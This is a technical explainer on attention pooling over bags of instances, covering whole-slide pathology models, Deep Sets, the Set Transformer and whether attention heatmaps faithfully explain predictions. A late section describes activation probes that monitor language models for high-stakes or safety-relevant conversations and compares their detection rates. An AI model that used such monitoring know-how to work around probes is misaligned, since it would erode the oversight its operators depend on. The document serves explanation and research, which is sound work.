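# Attention pooling over sets, and whether attention weights explain a model's decision

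## Unordered inputs, and three things an explanation might claim

A neural network uses attention pooling to merge a collection of items into a single vector. It computes a positive weight for each item, with the weights summing to one, and takes the weighted average. The order of the items does not affect the average, so the method suits data with no natural sequence, such as the cells in a blood sample or the patches of a very large image. People often interpret the weights as the reasons for the network's answer. Researchers in language processing began to dispute that interpretation in 2019. The same question matters in medicine, where papers include coloured maps of the weights beside automated diagnoses.

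A whole-slide image is a microscope scan of a stained slice of tissue, such as one from a biopsy. It can run to billions of pixels, too many for a network to process in one piece. A pathologist may diagnose the whole slide as tumour or no tumour without outlining the diseased parts, because outlining takes a lot of expert time. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018), which made attention pooling popular for such problems, describes how to handle both difficulties by cutting the image into small patches and treating them together as one example with one label.

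The patches form a *bag*, an unordered collection with one label for the whole collection, and each patch is an *instance*. It is called a bag rather than a set because repeats count, so two identical patches of fat are two instances.

A prediction takes three steps. An encoder network turns each patch into an *embedding*, a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers that records what the patch looks like. *Pooling* merges the embeddings into one vector, by sum, mean, maximum or weighted average. A *head*, sometimes just a single layer, turns the pooled vector into an output such as a 94% probability of tumour. If pooling uses a weighted average, software can colour each patch's location on the slide by its weight to produce a *heatmap*, usually with red for large weights and blue for small ones.

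### Invariance and equivariance

A function of a bag is *permutation invariant* if its output stays the same whatever the order of the instances. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, write the condition as

$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_M\}) = f(\{x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(M)}\})$$

for every permutation $\pi$, that is, every way of rearranging the numbers 1 to $M$. The three numbers 2, 5 and 11 have six possible orders. Their sum is 18 in all six and their maximum is 11, so sum and maximum are invariant. "First number minus last number" is not, since it gives −9 for (2, 5, 11) and 9 for (11, 5, 2).

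*Permutation equivariance* is a property of functions with one output per instance. Reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else:

$$f([x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(M)}]) = [f_{\pi(1)}(x),\dots,f_{\pi(M)}(x)]$$

Subtracting the mean is an example. The mean of 2, 5 and 11 is 6, so (2, 5, 11) becomes (−4, −1, 5), and (11, 2, 5) becomes (5, −4, −1). The number 11 becomes 5 whatever its position.

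Networks for unordered data often combine the two properties. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) describes a design in which equivariant layers process the instances and an invariant pooling step then removes the order. The attention weights of a slide network are equivariant, so each patch keeps its weight when the patches are shuffled, and the heatmap does not depend on their order. But the simplest networks of this kind receive the patches without their positions, so they cannot use the shape or border of a bright region that a viewer sees in the heatmap.

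### One label for many instances

Training on bag labels alone goes by the name *multiple instance learning*. Its standard assumption ties the label of the bag to labels that the instances have but that nobody has recorded. Let $y_k$ be the hidden label of instance $k$, 1 for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue. As Ilse and colleagues state the assumption, the bag's label $Y$ is 0 if every hidden label is 0, and otherwise it is 1. In short,

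$$Y = \max_k \, y_k.$$

One patch of tumour among ten thousand makes the slide positive. The instances with $y_k = 1$ are the *key instances*, which make the bag's true label positive.

Under this assumption, a negative label determines the hidden label of every patch on the slide, while a positive label guarantees only that at least one patch contains tumour. A negative slide has no key instances, but its attention weights still sum to one, and some patches will usually receive more weight than others. The assumption also does not fit every task. A grade that depends on how much of the tissue is diseased is not a maximum over hidden yes-or-no labels, so "key instance" needs another definition for that task.

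### From scores to weights

The weights come from a *softmax*. The network first computes a raw number for each instance, its *attention score* $s_k$, which may be negative; in the 2018 model a small two-layer network computes it from the embedding. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives *attention weights* of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Terminology varies between papers. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026), for example, calls the weight used to pool the embeddings an "attention score".

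Every weight depends on every score. Removing the patch that scored 2 raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, although those two patches have not changed. Adding 10 to all three scores does not change the weights. A weight is therefore a share within one bag, and it means little unless we know how many patches the bag contains. If ten thousand patches have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.0001.

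Drawing the map can also involve rescaling the values. For the heatmaps in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), the software rescales each slide's values linearly to run from 0 to 1. This turns weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into 1, 0.26 and 0, and weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 into 1, 0 and 0, so the nearly equal weights produce the map with more contrast.

### What a reader may take a heatmap to mean

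Suppose a pathologist sees red over one cluster of glands on an attention map. She may conclude that the tumour is there. This is a claim about the tissue, that the red patches are key instances, and labels for single patches would check it. She may also conclude that the network answered "tumour" because of those patches. If this claim about the network is true, the map is *faithful*, and we can test it by altering the input or the model and recording what happens to the output. Finally, the map is *plausible* if it simply convinces her, and we can find out how plausible it is to pathologists in general by asking them.

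In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness and plausibility need separate tests. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts a reason that played no part in the prediction, which they think may be the worst case.

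Jacovi and Goldberg draw several rules from the distinction. Tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Nor should they use correct answers supplied by people, since an explanation should work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. A pathologist's outline of the tumour on a slide can therefore confirm that a map found the key instances, but not that the map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also make no exception for explanations built into a model, such as attention weights, and think the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be tested like any other.

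Better decisions by users also do not show that an explanation reflects how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

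Researchers who use heatmaps as explanations assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, but do not endorse it. The assumption makes a heatmap's faithfulness testable, because erasing the parts with the highest values should change the output and erasing those with the lowest should not. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, add that the direction must be right, since a part with a large weight may push the model away from its prediction. For slides, the assumption of independence is doubtful. If either of two tumour patches is enough for a positive answer, erasing one of them changes almost nothing, although the answer rests on the pair.

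No explanation is likely to pass such tests on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that an explanation approximates what the model did and so loses information, which means it must be wrong for some inputs. A single counterexample is therefore easy to find and proves little. They ask for degrees of faithfulness, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs, to show when a method is faithful enough to be useful. That seems right, though they leave it to others to work out how to measure faithfulness, and surgery will presumably require more of it than debugging.

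### One slide, several maps

An invented example shows how the claims differ. Technicians at one hospital put a dot of green ink on most cancer slides before scanning them, and a network trained on these slides comes to depend on the ink. A new slide has 1,000 patches, of which 40 show tumour and 3 show ink. The network gives a 94% probability of tumour. Removing the ink patches lowers that probability to 15%, while removing the tumour patches lowers it only to 93%.

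Map A colours the ink red. It is faithful, but it misses every key instance, and no pathologist would accept it as grounds for a diagnosis. Map B colours the 40 tumour patches, so it finds the key instances and looks plausible, but it is unfaithful. An engineer would learn far more from map A, because it reveals the model's reliance on the ink, which map B hides. A map can also be plausible without finding the key instances. For example, map C might colour inflamed tissue that resembles tumour closely enough to mislead most readers.

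In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) list pen marks, tissue folds and scanner signatures among the artefacts on which a model may focus. They distinguish *causal validity* (whether altering the region changes the prediction) from *causability* (whether the explanation fits established knowledge of the disease), and note that a model can satisfy one without the other. Their definition of causability includes both expert agreement and clinical criteria, so it overlaps with both plausibility and the key-instance claim. These two are hard to separate in practice because experts' visual judgement is often the only source of patch labels.

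Researchers sometimes merge these claims. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) start from the usual definition, that a faithful measure of importance represents the true reasoning behind a decision. To make this more concrete, they divide a text's words into those a human reader would judge relevant and those the reader would judge irrelevant, and expect faithful attention to put most of its weight on the relevant words. Applied to the slide, that standard would pass map B and fail map A. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points to the same risk in medicine, where clinicians mostly want to know whether a highlighted area looks like disease, while tests that alter the input measure how the explanation relates to the prediction.

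### Heatmaps as evidence in 2026

Innani and colleagues surveyed more than 100 studies and report that pathology researchers still judge explanations mainly by looking at heatmaps, with little quantitative validation. Some papers make only modest claims based on their heatmaps. For example, *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* presents its attention maps only as "qualitative, pathology-reviewed evidence".

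Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, built a model for diagnosing brain tissue during surgery, when a pathologist has only minutes to examine a frozen section. Identifying lymphoma is especially important because surgeons generally avoid removing it extensively. An encoder, which they adapted on 27,930 slides, turns patches into embeddings. DSMIL, an attention-based pooling method with a different formula from the 2018 model's, then combines the embeddings. The model was right on 90.2% of 102 slides from cases in which imaging or the frozen-section report had left lymphoma in doubt.

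The team projected the attention weights back onto the slides to examine "whether the slide-level predictions were supported by pathologically meaningful regions". In their examples, the high weights fell on crowded cells with abnormal nuclei for tumour and on dense infiltrates of abnormal lymphoid-looking cells for lymphoma, while sparse tissue received lower weights. They describe the system as giving local pathologists "localized tissue evidence" to review. A match between the high-weight regions and what a pathologist would look for makes the maps plausible and gives some reason to think that they locate key instances. Whether the predictions were "supported by" those regions is a question of faithfulness, which requires a test that alters the regions.

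In the paper's reader study, three junior pathologists raised the share of lymphomas they recognised from 81.6% to 94.7% with the model's assistance. This is good evidence that the assistance helps, but, as with the punctuation marks, it is not evidence that the weights reflect how the model reached its output.

Elsewhere in the paper, Liu, Guo and colleagues use the weights for analysis as well as illustration. They treat them as "patch contribution scores", take the 100 highest-scoring patches from each slide, sort these into ten tissue types and compare tumours with and without particular mutations. For instance, tumours without a mutation in the IDH genes had a larger share of an atypical, fast-growing type. The mutations were identified from laboratory reports, so the comparison holds for the highly weighted tissue even if the weights don't faithfully reflect how the model made its prediction.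 The separate claim that the model predicted the mutation from those patches is true only if the weights measure how much each patch contributed to the prediction.

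## Deep Sets and the Set Transformer: what building in order-independence gains and costs

Attention pooling belongs to a family of networks that ignore the order of their input by design. The head of such a network receives only what pooling passes on, so anything that pooling discards cannot affect the prediction. The simplest member of the family is Deep Sets, which Zaheer and colleagues proposed in 2017. Its output has the form

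$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big).$$

The encoder $\phi$ processes each instance separately. The network then adds the embeddings entry by entry and passes the sum to the head $\rho$, so it combines instances only by addition.

A sum of vectors, each computed from a single number, can keep enough information to recover the variance of a bag of numbers. Let the encoder be $\phi(x) = (1, x, x^2)$. The bag 2, 5, 11 gives the vectors (1, 2, 4), (1, 5, 25) and (1, 11, 121), which add up to (3, 18, 150). The head $\rho$ divides the second and third entries by the first to get a mean of 6 and a mean square of 50, so the variance is $50 - 6^2 = 14$. The model can therefore measure how spread out the numbers are, even though the encoder handles each one separately. In a real Deep Sets model, $\phi$ and $\rho$ are both neural networks, trained together.

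### What the built-in assumption gains

A bag of $n$ instances has $n!$ orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten instances. A network that reads its input in sequence has to learn from examples to give the same output for all of them, whereas Deep Sets is built to do so.

Sharing one $\phi$ also saves parameters. What $\phi$ learns about a tumour patch applies wherever that patch appears in the list. Zaheer and colleagues show that a single layer mapping $n$ numbers to $n$ numbers is equivariant only if all the diagonal weights in its matrix are equal to each other and all the off-diagonal weights are equal to each other. Such a layer has two free values, while an ordinary one has $n^2$ weights. For $n = 100$, that is 2 instead of 10,000.

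The bag size can vary, because a sum can have any number of terms. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add at most ten digits and tested them on as many as 100. Deep Sets was much more accurate on the longer bags than two recurrent networks of similar size, which read the digits one at a time. In a second version, the digits were handwritten images and the only label was their total, so $\phi$ had to learn to recognize digits from the totals alone. An encoder that misreads 1% of digits will make at least one mistake in about 40% of bags of 50. The observed error was close to that, which suggests that the model misread digits but added correctly. The task favors Deep Sets, however, because the correct answer is itself a sum.

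An order-independent model can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because both are the same bag of words. A designer can fix this by including the position in each instance, so that the bag contains pairs such as (dog, 1) and (bites, 2). A less obvious drawback is that the model has to represent the whole bag with one total of fixed length.

### How long the total has to be

In theory, a single number is enough to represent a whole set. Zaheer and colleagues proved that if the elements come from a countable universe, one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, then every order-independent function of a set has the Deep Sets form. The proof gives element number $c$ the value $4^{-c}$. A set with elements 1 and 3 has the total $1/4 + 1/64$, which is 0.101 in base 4, so $\rho$ can recover the members from the digits. This encoding fails for bags, which can contain repeated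 elements, because four copies of element 2 add up to $4 \times 1/16 = 1/4$, the same as one copy of element 1. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) fixed this for finite bags in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, but they also found a more serious problem.

The countable theorem does not cover every practical case, even though a computer stores only finitely many values. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*. There are $2^{524288}$ possible greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, and even if the numbering starts with those that show something recognisable, some of them will have enormous numbers. The image numbered $2^{65536}$ changes the total by one part in $4^{2^{65536}}$, which no hardware can register. The head would need to respond to vanishingly small changes everywhere in its input, whereas neural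 networks with the usual activation functions compute continuous functions.

For continuous $\phi$ and $\rho$, however, Wagstaff and colleagues proved that a total with $n$ entries is enough to represent every continuous order-independent function on bags of up to $n$ single numbers, and that with fewer entries some of these functions cannot be represented. This refuted Zaheer and colleagues' conjecture that the form would hold exactly for bags of any size.

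The maximum is one of the functions that need all $n$ entries. Suppose the total were enough to work out the largest number in any bag of up to $n$ numbers. Subtracting the $\phi$ vector of that number leaves the total of a bag with one number fewer, so repeating the step recovers the entire bag. Every bag would therefore need a different total, but any continuous function that maps $n$ freely varying numbers to fewer than $n$ numbers must give two different bags the same total.

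Exact representation isn't needed in practice, and the maximum is easy to approximate with a total that has only one entry. If $\phi(x) = e^{ax}$ and $\rho(t) = (\log t)/a$, the result is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most $(\log n)/a$, which shrinks as $a$ grows. For the bag 2, 5, 11 and $a = 1$, the formula gives 11.003.

The 2021 paper shows that other functions are difficult even to approximate. Its example is a function that sorts $n$ numbers between −1 and 1 from largest to smallest, then alternately adds and subtracts them. If the total has $n - 1$ entries, one fewer than necessary, Deep Sets has a worst-case error on this function no lower than that of a model that always outputs the same value.

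We can check the claim by hand for two numbers, where the function is the gap between them, apart from a constant. The gap runs from 0 to 2, so a model that always outputs 1 is wrong by at most 1. If the total has a single entry and $\phi$ is continuous, there is a point $x$ between −1 and 1 where $\phi(x)$ is halfway between $\phi(-1)$ and $\phi(1)$. The bags $\{-1, 1\}$ and $\{x, x\}$ then have the same total, so $\rho$ gives the same output for both. Their gaps are 2 and 0, so that output is wrong by at least 1 for one of them. With two entries, the total can hold the sum and the sum of squares, which together determine the gap.

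These are worst-case results about what a model can represent. Some functions need far fewer than $n$ entries (the sum needs one), and Wagstaff and colleagues warn that $n$ entries do not guarantee that training will find a good $\phi$ and $\rho$. Using more than $n$ entries may help.

Slide patches are vectors, and for years the known minimum for vectors was no higher than for single numbers. Sved, Nambiar and Siegel (2026) raised it in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling*. For bags of $n$ vectors with $d$ entries each, the total needs at least $d(n-1)$ entries for universality, and an earlier result showed that $2nd + 1$ are enough. For 10,000 patches with embeddings of 1,000 numbers, the minimum is 9,999,000 entries, while a weighted average of those embeddings has 1,000. A diagnosis may well be a function that needs far fewer entries than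 the minimum, so the bound doesn't show that slide models are inadequate. But the universality of Deep Sets doesn't show that a particular slide model loses nothing when it pools.

### Sum, mean and maximum

Replacing the sum with a mean or a maximum changes which bags the head can tell apart. The table shows three changes to the bag 2, 5, 11, with $\phi(x) = x$.

| Bag | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
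| 2, 5, 11 | 18 | 6 | 11 |
| 2, 2, 5, 5, 11, 11 | 36 | 6 | 11 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 2, 11 | 15 | 5 | 11 |

The numbers 2, 5, 11 and 6, 6, 6 both sum to 18, but a $\phi$ that squares each number separates them, since the sums become 150 and 108. The mean and the maximum give the same result for a bag and its doubled version, in which every vector appears twice, whatever $\phi$ is used. This is why, as *Fourier Sliced-Wasserstein Embedding for Multisets and Measures* (2025) notes, pooling by mean or maximum cannot give every bag a different vector. Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, likewise call the sum the most expressive of the three, but point to experiments in which the mean or the maximum performed better.

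The sum is the most expressive of these pooling choices, but it can work worse than the maximum when a slide has many patches. Suppose a slide has one tumour patch among 10,000, and $\phi$ outputs 1 for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue. The sum and the maximum are both 1, but the mean is 0.0001, which a head could easily fail to distinguish from 0. If $\phi$ is slightly off and outputs 0.01 for healthy patches, a completely healthy slide has a sum of 100, far more than the 1 that a tumour patch would contribute, while its maximum is only 0.01.

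Attention pooling becomes a plain mean when all the scores are equal, and it picks out a single instance when one score is far above the rest. Because the weights sum to one, they cannot be used to count the instances in the bag.

That flexibility makes the output less stable. Nikolentzos and Skianis studied whether pooling functions are *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that a small change to a bag can cause only a proportionately small change in the pooled vector. They measured the change to the bag with three distances. When bag sizes vary, the sum, the mean and the maximum are each Lipschitz continuous under exactly one of the three. Some attention pooling functions are not Lipschitz continuous under any of them, even when all bags are the same size.

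A small invented example shows the problem. Two patches have the embeddings (0, 0) and (0, 1000), and the attention score is the first entry. The scores are equal, so each weight is 0.5 and the second entry of the pooled vector is 500. Changing the second embedding to (0.1, 1000) raises its weight to 0.525 and the pooled entry to 525. A shift of 0.1 in the input has moved the output by 25, and a number larger than 1000 would have moved it further. Embeddings in a trained network stay within some range, which limits the effect. But a small change in a weight can still come with a large change in what the head receives, because the weight multiplies an embedding whose size the heatmap does not show.

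### From single instances to pairs

Some questions depend on how instances go together. Wagstaff and colleagues give the example of judging whether a set of ingredients will make a good meal. An encoder that receives one ingredient at a time can record the presence of garlic and, separately, of vanilla, but the head has to detect that they clash. In principle, the head can do this if the summed vector has enough dimensions, but it has to learn how from scratch.

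*Janossy pooling*, which Murphy and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the encoder take several instances at once. In its full form, it applies an order-sensitive network to all $n!$ orderings of the bag and averages the results, which takes far too much computation for large bags. The usual compromise is to apply the network to every ordered group of $k$ instances, so the computation grows as $n^k$. Deep Sets is the case $k = 1$. With $k = 2$, the encoder receives ordered pairs, and 10,000 patches form almost 100 million pairs.

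Larger groups shorten the total in the extreme case where $k = n$. The encoder then receives the whole bag and can compute the answer itself, so one entry is enough. In 2021, Wagstaff and colleagues could not rule out that, with pairs, a total of two entries would be enough for bags of any size. Sved and colleagues have since ruled this out by showing that the required total grows at least in proportion to the $k$-th root of $d(n-k)$. For pairs, it therefore grows at least with the square root of the bag size.

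### The Set Transformer

*Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) added comparisons between pairs of instances to the encoder using *self-attention*, the mechanism behind today's language models. Learned matrices turn each embedding into three vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update instance $i$, the network multiplies that instance's query by each instance's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives one attention score per instance. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network uses the weighted sum of the values to compute the new vector for instance $i$. It does the same for every instance in the bag.

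Lee and colleagues wrap this calculation in a *set attention block*. The block adds the old embedding to the result, so that the instance keeps some of its own content, then normalises the vector and passes it through a small network. It also runs several attention calculations in parallel. Each is called a "head", but is unrelated to the prediction head in this text. They took the design from the Transformer, the 2017 language architecture, and left out the part that encodes position, so the block is permutation equivariant.

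Comparing every instance with every other takes so much memory that bags of more than 2,000 instances did not fit on the graphics card Lee and colleagues used. Their more efficient block uses $m$ *inducing points*, extra vectors that the network learns during training. The inducing points first attend to the bag, which gives $m$ summary vectors. The instances then attend to those summaries, so two instances can influence each other only through the summaries.

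For pooling, the network uses a *seed vector*, a learned query that is the same for every bag. It multiplies the seed by each instance's key to get a score, then applies the softmax and weighted sum as before. With one seed and one attention calculation, this is roughly the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues. For a task with several related outputs, such as the centres of four clusters, the network uses one seed per output, and a further attention block lets the pooled vectors exchange information. The next table lists the number of attention scores each step needs in a single attention calculation.

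| Step | Scores for $n$ instances | With $n$ = 10,000, $m$ = 16 and one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention block | $n^2$ | 100,000,000 |
| Block with $m$ inducing points | $2nm$ | 320,000 |
| Pooling with $k$ seeds | $nk$ | 10,000 |

Lee and colleagues tested the encoder and the pooling separately. In one task, the network received six to ten images of handwritten characters and had to count the different characters. In another, it received between 100 and 500 image embeddings from four classes and had to find the four clusters. The clustering score measures agreement with the true grouping, where 1 is perfect agreement.

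| Encoder | Pooling | Counting: share correct | Clustering: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each instance alone | Mean | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Each instance alone | Learned seeds | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Self-attention | Mean | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Self-attention | Learned seeds | 0.60 | 0.90 |

For counting, nearly all the improvement came from self-attention in the encoder, which makes sense because deciding whether two images show the same character requires comparing them. For clustering, the learned seeds mattered more. But when the task was to recognise objects from 5,000 points on their surface, an encoder with inducing points reached 90.4% accuracy with plain pooling and only 87.8% with a learned seed. Lee and colleagues suspect that such large sets already held enough information without complex comparisons. These 2019 results come from small networks and mainly show that the best place for attention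 depends on the task.

### What the universality proof covers

Lee and colleagues also state that the Set Transformer can approximate any permutation-invariant function. In their proof, which is in the paper's supplement, they change the network in two ways.

The proof requires pooling to produce a sum, but softmax weights produce an average. It therefore replaces the softmax with an activation $\omega(s) = 1 + f(s)$, where $f$ is any activation function with $f(0) = 0$. With the seed vector set to zero, every score is zero and every weight is exactly 1, so pooling adds up the values. With a softmax, the same zero seed gives each of $n$ instances the weight $1/n$ and produces the mean, as shown in another lemma in the supplement. Lee and colleagues used a softmax in their experiments, so the proof does not apply to the network they trained when bags vary in size. If all bags have the same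 size, the difference is harmless because the head can multiply the mean by $n$.

The other change switches off self-attention. The proof sets one matrix in every encoder block to zero, so each instance passes through the encoder on its own. This reduces the model to Deep Sets, and the proof ends by citing the Deep Sets theorem. The result therefore shows that a modified Set Transformer can reproduce Deep Sets, but the construction needs an equally long pooled vector and gives no reason to prefer self-attention. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the proof had to ignore the interactions between instances, whereas in their experiments self-attention in the encoder was crucial for good performance.

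### Weights on vectors that already contain other instances

Self-attention changes what a pooling weight refers to. In Deep Sets, and in attention pooling with an encoder that processes each patch separately, the vector at position $i$ contains information about patch $i$ only. After a self-attention block, that vector is a *contextual embedding*, which also contains information from other patches in the bag, so the pooling weight at position $i$ applies to the mixture.

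In a simplified case we can follow the mixing exactly. Let $x_j$ be the original embedding of patch $j$, let $b_{ij}$ be the self-attention weight with which it enters the new vector $z_i$, and let $a_i$ be the pooling weight of $z_i$. If the block does nothing but average, the pooled vector is

$$\sum_i a_i z_i = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i a_i b_{ij}\Big) x_j,$$

and the bracket gives the share that patch $j$ really has in it. Here are invented numbers for three patches.

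| | From patch 1 | From patch 2 | From patch 3 | Pooling weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New vector 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| New vector 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New vector 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Share in the pooled vector | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.65 | |

Patch 3 supplies 65% of the pooled vector and patch 1 only 18%, but a heatmap of the pooling weights would colour patch 1 bright red and the other two blue. If patch 3 contains the tumour, the heatmap would not highlight it, even though the prediction depends on it.

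Multiplying the weights through the layers, as in the last row, corrects the map in this example but not in general. A real block also adds the old embedding back in, transforms the values with learned matrices and applies a further network, so no single table of shares describes what it does. Trained networks also differ in how much they mix the vectors. If a block passes each embedding through mostly unchanged, each pooling weight still mainly reflects the element it is assigned to, as a viewer would assume.

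Contextual embeddings also make a deletion test ambiguous. The test can either set patch 3's pooling weight to zero and rescale the others, or take the patch out of the bag before the encoder runs. These procedures give the same result when the encoder handles each patch alone, but not after self-attention, because zeroing the weight leaves content from patch 3 in new vector 1. Only taking the patch out before encoding tests whether the prediction depended on it.

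### Attention probes on language models

The same question has come up in monitoring language models. A *probe* is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the vectors the model computes internally for each token (a word or a piece of one). A text has many tokens and the probe has to give one answer, so it must pool their vectors. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the *attention probe*, which is attention pooling with the tokens as instances and the language model as the encoder. A trained query scores each token, and the head is a linear classifier.

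McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations from one layer of the open language model Llama-3.3-70B, using several kinds of pooling. Mean pooling did best on the smaller datasets. Using only the last token worked poorly throughout, probably because the label often depends on context from the whole conversation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model they used as a classifier.

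Later evidence also gives reason to doubt that learned weights are generally better. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared an attention probe with mean pooling in diagnostic runs on six language models, and the attention probe was consistently worse. Balancing the two classes in the training data helped a lot, which suggests the weights were hard to train. But on longer answers in one dataset, the balanced probe still did clearly worse than mean pooling.

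Some attention probes take order into account. EleutherAI's *attention probes* add a learned, position-dependent term to each token's score, so the same activations in another order get different weights. Even without that term, the activations come from a model for which order matters, and each one already contains information from earlier tokens. If a probe puts most of its weight on the full stop at the end of a threat, it may be detecting the content of the whole sentence, carried in the vector at that position, rather than the full stop itself.

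## The 2018 attention pooling model

In 2018 most neural networks for multiple instance learning pooled with a mean or, more often, a maximum. Neither rule has learnable parameters, so training can change the vectors that enter the pooling step but not how the step combines them. A few alternatives had adjustable parameters but used the same values for every bag. Ilse and colleagues wanted a rule that training could fit to the task and that could weight the instances of each bag differently. They also wanted doctors to receive the important regions of an image along with the diagnosis. They cited the European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect that year, and read it as giving people a right to an explanation of a decision.

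### Pooling scores or pooling embeddings

A network can pool either after or before it classifies. In the *instance-level* approach, it scores each patch between 0 and 1, then merges the scores into a probability for the bag. In the *embedding-level* approach, it merges the patch embeddings into one vector, which the head then classifies.

A pooling rule can work for embeddings but fail for instance scores, or the reverse. Suppose an instance-level network gives three patches the scores 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90, and the third contains tumour. The maximum is 0.90, which correctly indicates tumour, but the mean is 0.32, which most people would read as a negative result. Ilse and colleagues therefore rule out the mean for scores, though they think it can work for embeddings, where a head still has to interpret the average. The maximum is harder to train with because its value depends on one patch,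 so the other patches in the bag have no effect on that training step.

Instance-level networks produce scores that can be plotted directly as a heatmap. But training uses only the bag's label, so a wrong score for a single patch can go uncorrected. Ilse and colleagues cite studies from 2015 in which such methods had low accuracy on single instances and gave conflicting results for them. Embedding-level networks tended to classify bags better but produced no scores for individual patches.

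Attention pooling is an embedding-level method, but it also gives each instance a weight. Ilse and colleagues note that the attention network "does not provide scores as the instance-based classifier does", but they think the weight can stand in for such a score. Training maximises the likelihood of the bag labels and does not directly reward the weights for finding key instances, so any success at finding them is a by-product of learning to classify bags.

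### The formula

Let $h_k$ be the embedding of instance $k$, a vector of $d$ numbers, in a bag of $n$ instances. The pooled vector $z$ is

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\big(w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\big(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\big)}.$$

$V$ is a matrix with $L$ rows and $d$ columns. Multiplying it by $h_k$ gives $L$ numbers, each a different weighted sum of the embedding's entries. The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The vector $w$ also has $L$ entries. To apply $w^\top$, the network multiplies each entry of $w$ by the matching $\tanh$ value and adds up the products, which gives the attention score $s_k$. The rest of the formula is the softmax. The network learns $V$ and $w$ together with the encoder and the head.

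For a small example, let $d = L = 2$, let $V$ leave the embedding unchanged, and let $w = (2, -1)$.

| Embedding | After tanh | Attention score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.76, 0) | 1.52 | 0.37 |
| (3, 0) | (0.995, 0) | 1.99 | 0.59 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.76) | −0.76 | 0.04 |

The pooled vector is the weighted average of the first column, (2.15, 0.04). Tripling an embedding from (1, 0) to (3, 0) raises its score by less than a third, because the hyperbolic tangent levels off. Each score depends on only one embedding, so if the encoder also processes each patch separately, a patch cannot score higher for being unusual in its bag.

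Ilse and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256 for $L$ and found only minor differences. In their networks for tissue images, the embeddings had 512 entries and $L$ was 128, so $V$ and $w$ together had 65,664 parameters.

They also proposed a *gated* version. Between −1 and 1 the hyperbolic tangent is close to a straight line (for instance, $\tanh 0.5 = 0.46$). If all the entries of $Vh_k$ are small, the score is therefore almost a plain weighted sum of the embedding's entries, which limits the patterns it can pick out. The gated score is

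$$s_k = w^\top\big(\tanh(V h_k) \odot \mathrm{sigm}(U h_k)\big).$$

$U$ is a second learned matrix of the same shape as $V$. The sigmoid function, $\mathrm{sigm}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns each entry of $Uh_k$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Each sigmoid entry is a gate that can bring the matching entry of the other vector close to 0.

Suppose the first entry of an embedding measures crowded nuclei and the second measures blur. The first entry of $w$ is 2, and the first gate is $\mathrm{sigm}(-4 \times \text{blur})$. A sharp patch, with a crowding value of 1 and a blur value of 0, gets $2 \times 0.76 \times 0.5 = 0.76$ from this part of the score. A patch with the same crowding value but a blur value of 1 gets only 0.03. The plain version would need several rows of $V$ to approximate that interaction. The gate adds a second matrix, which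 brings the total for the tissue networks to 131,200 numbers.

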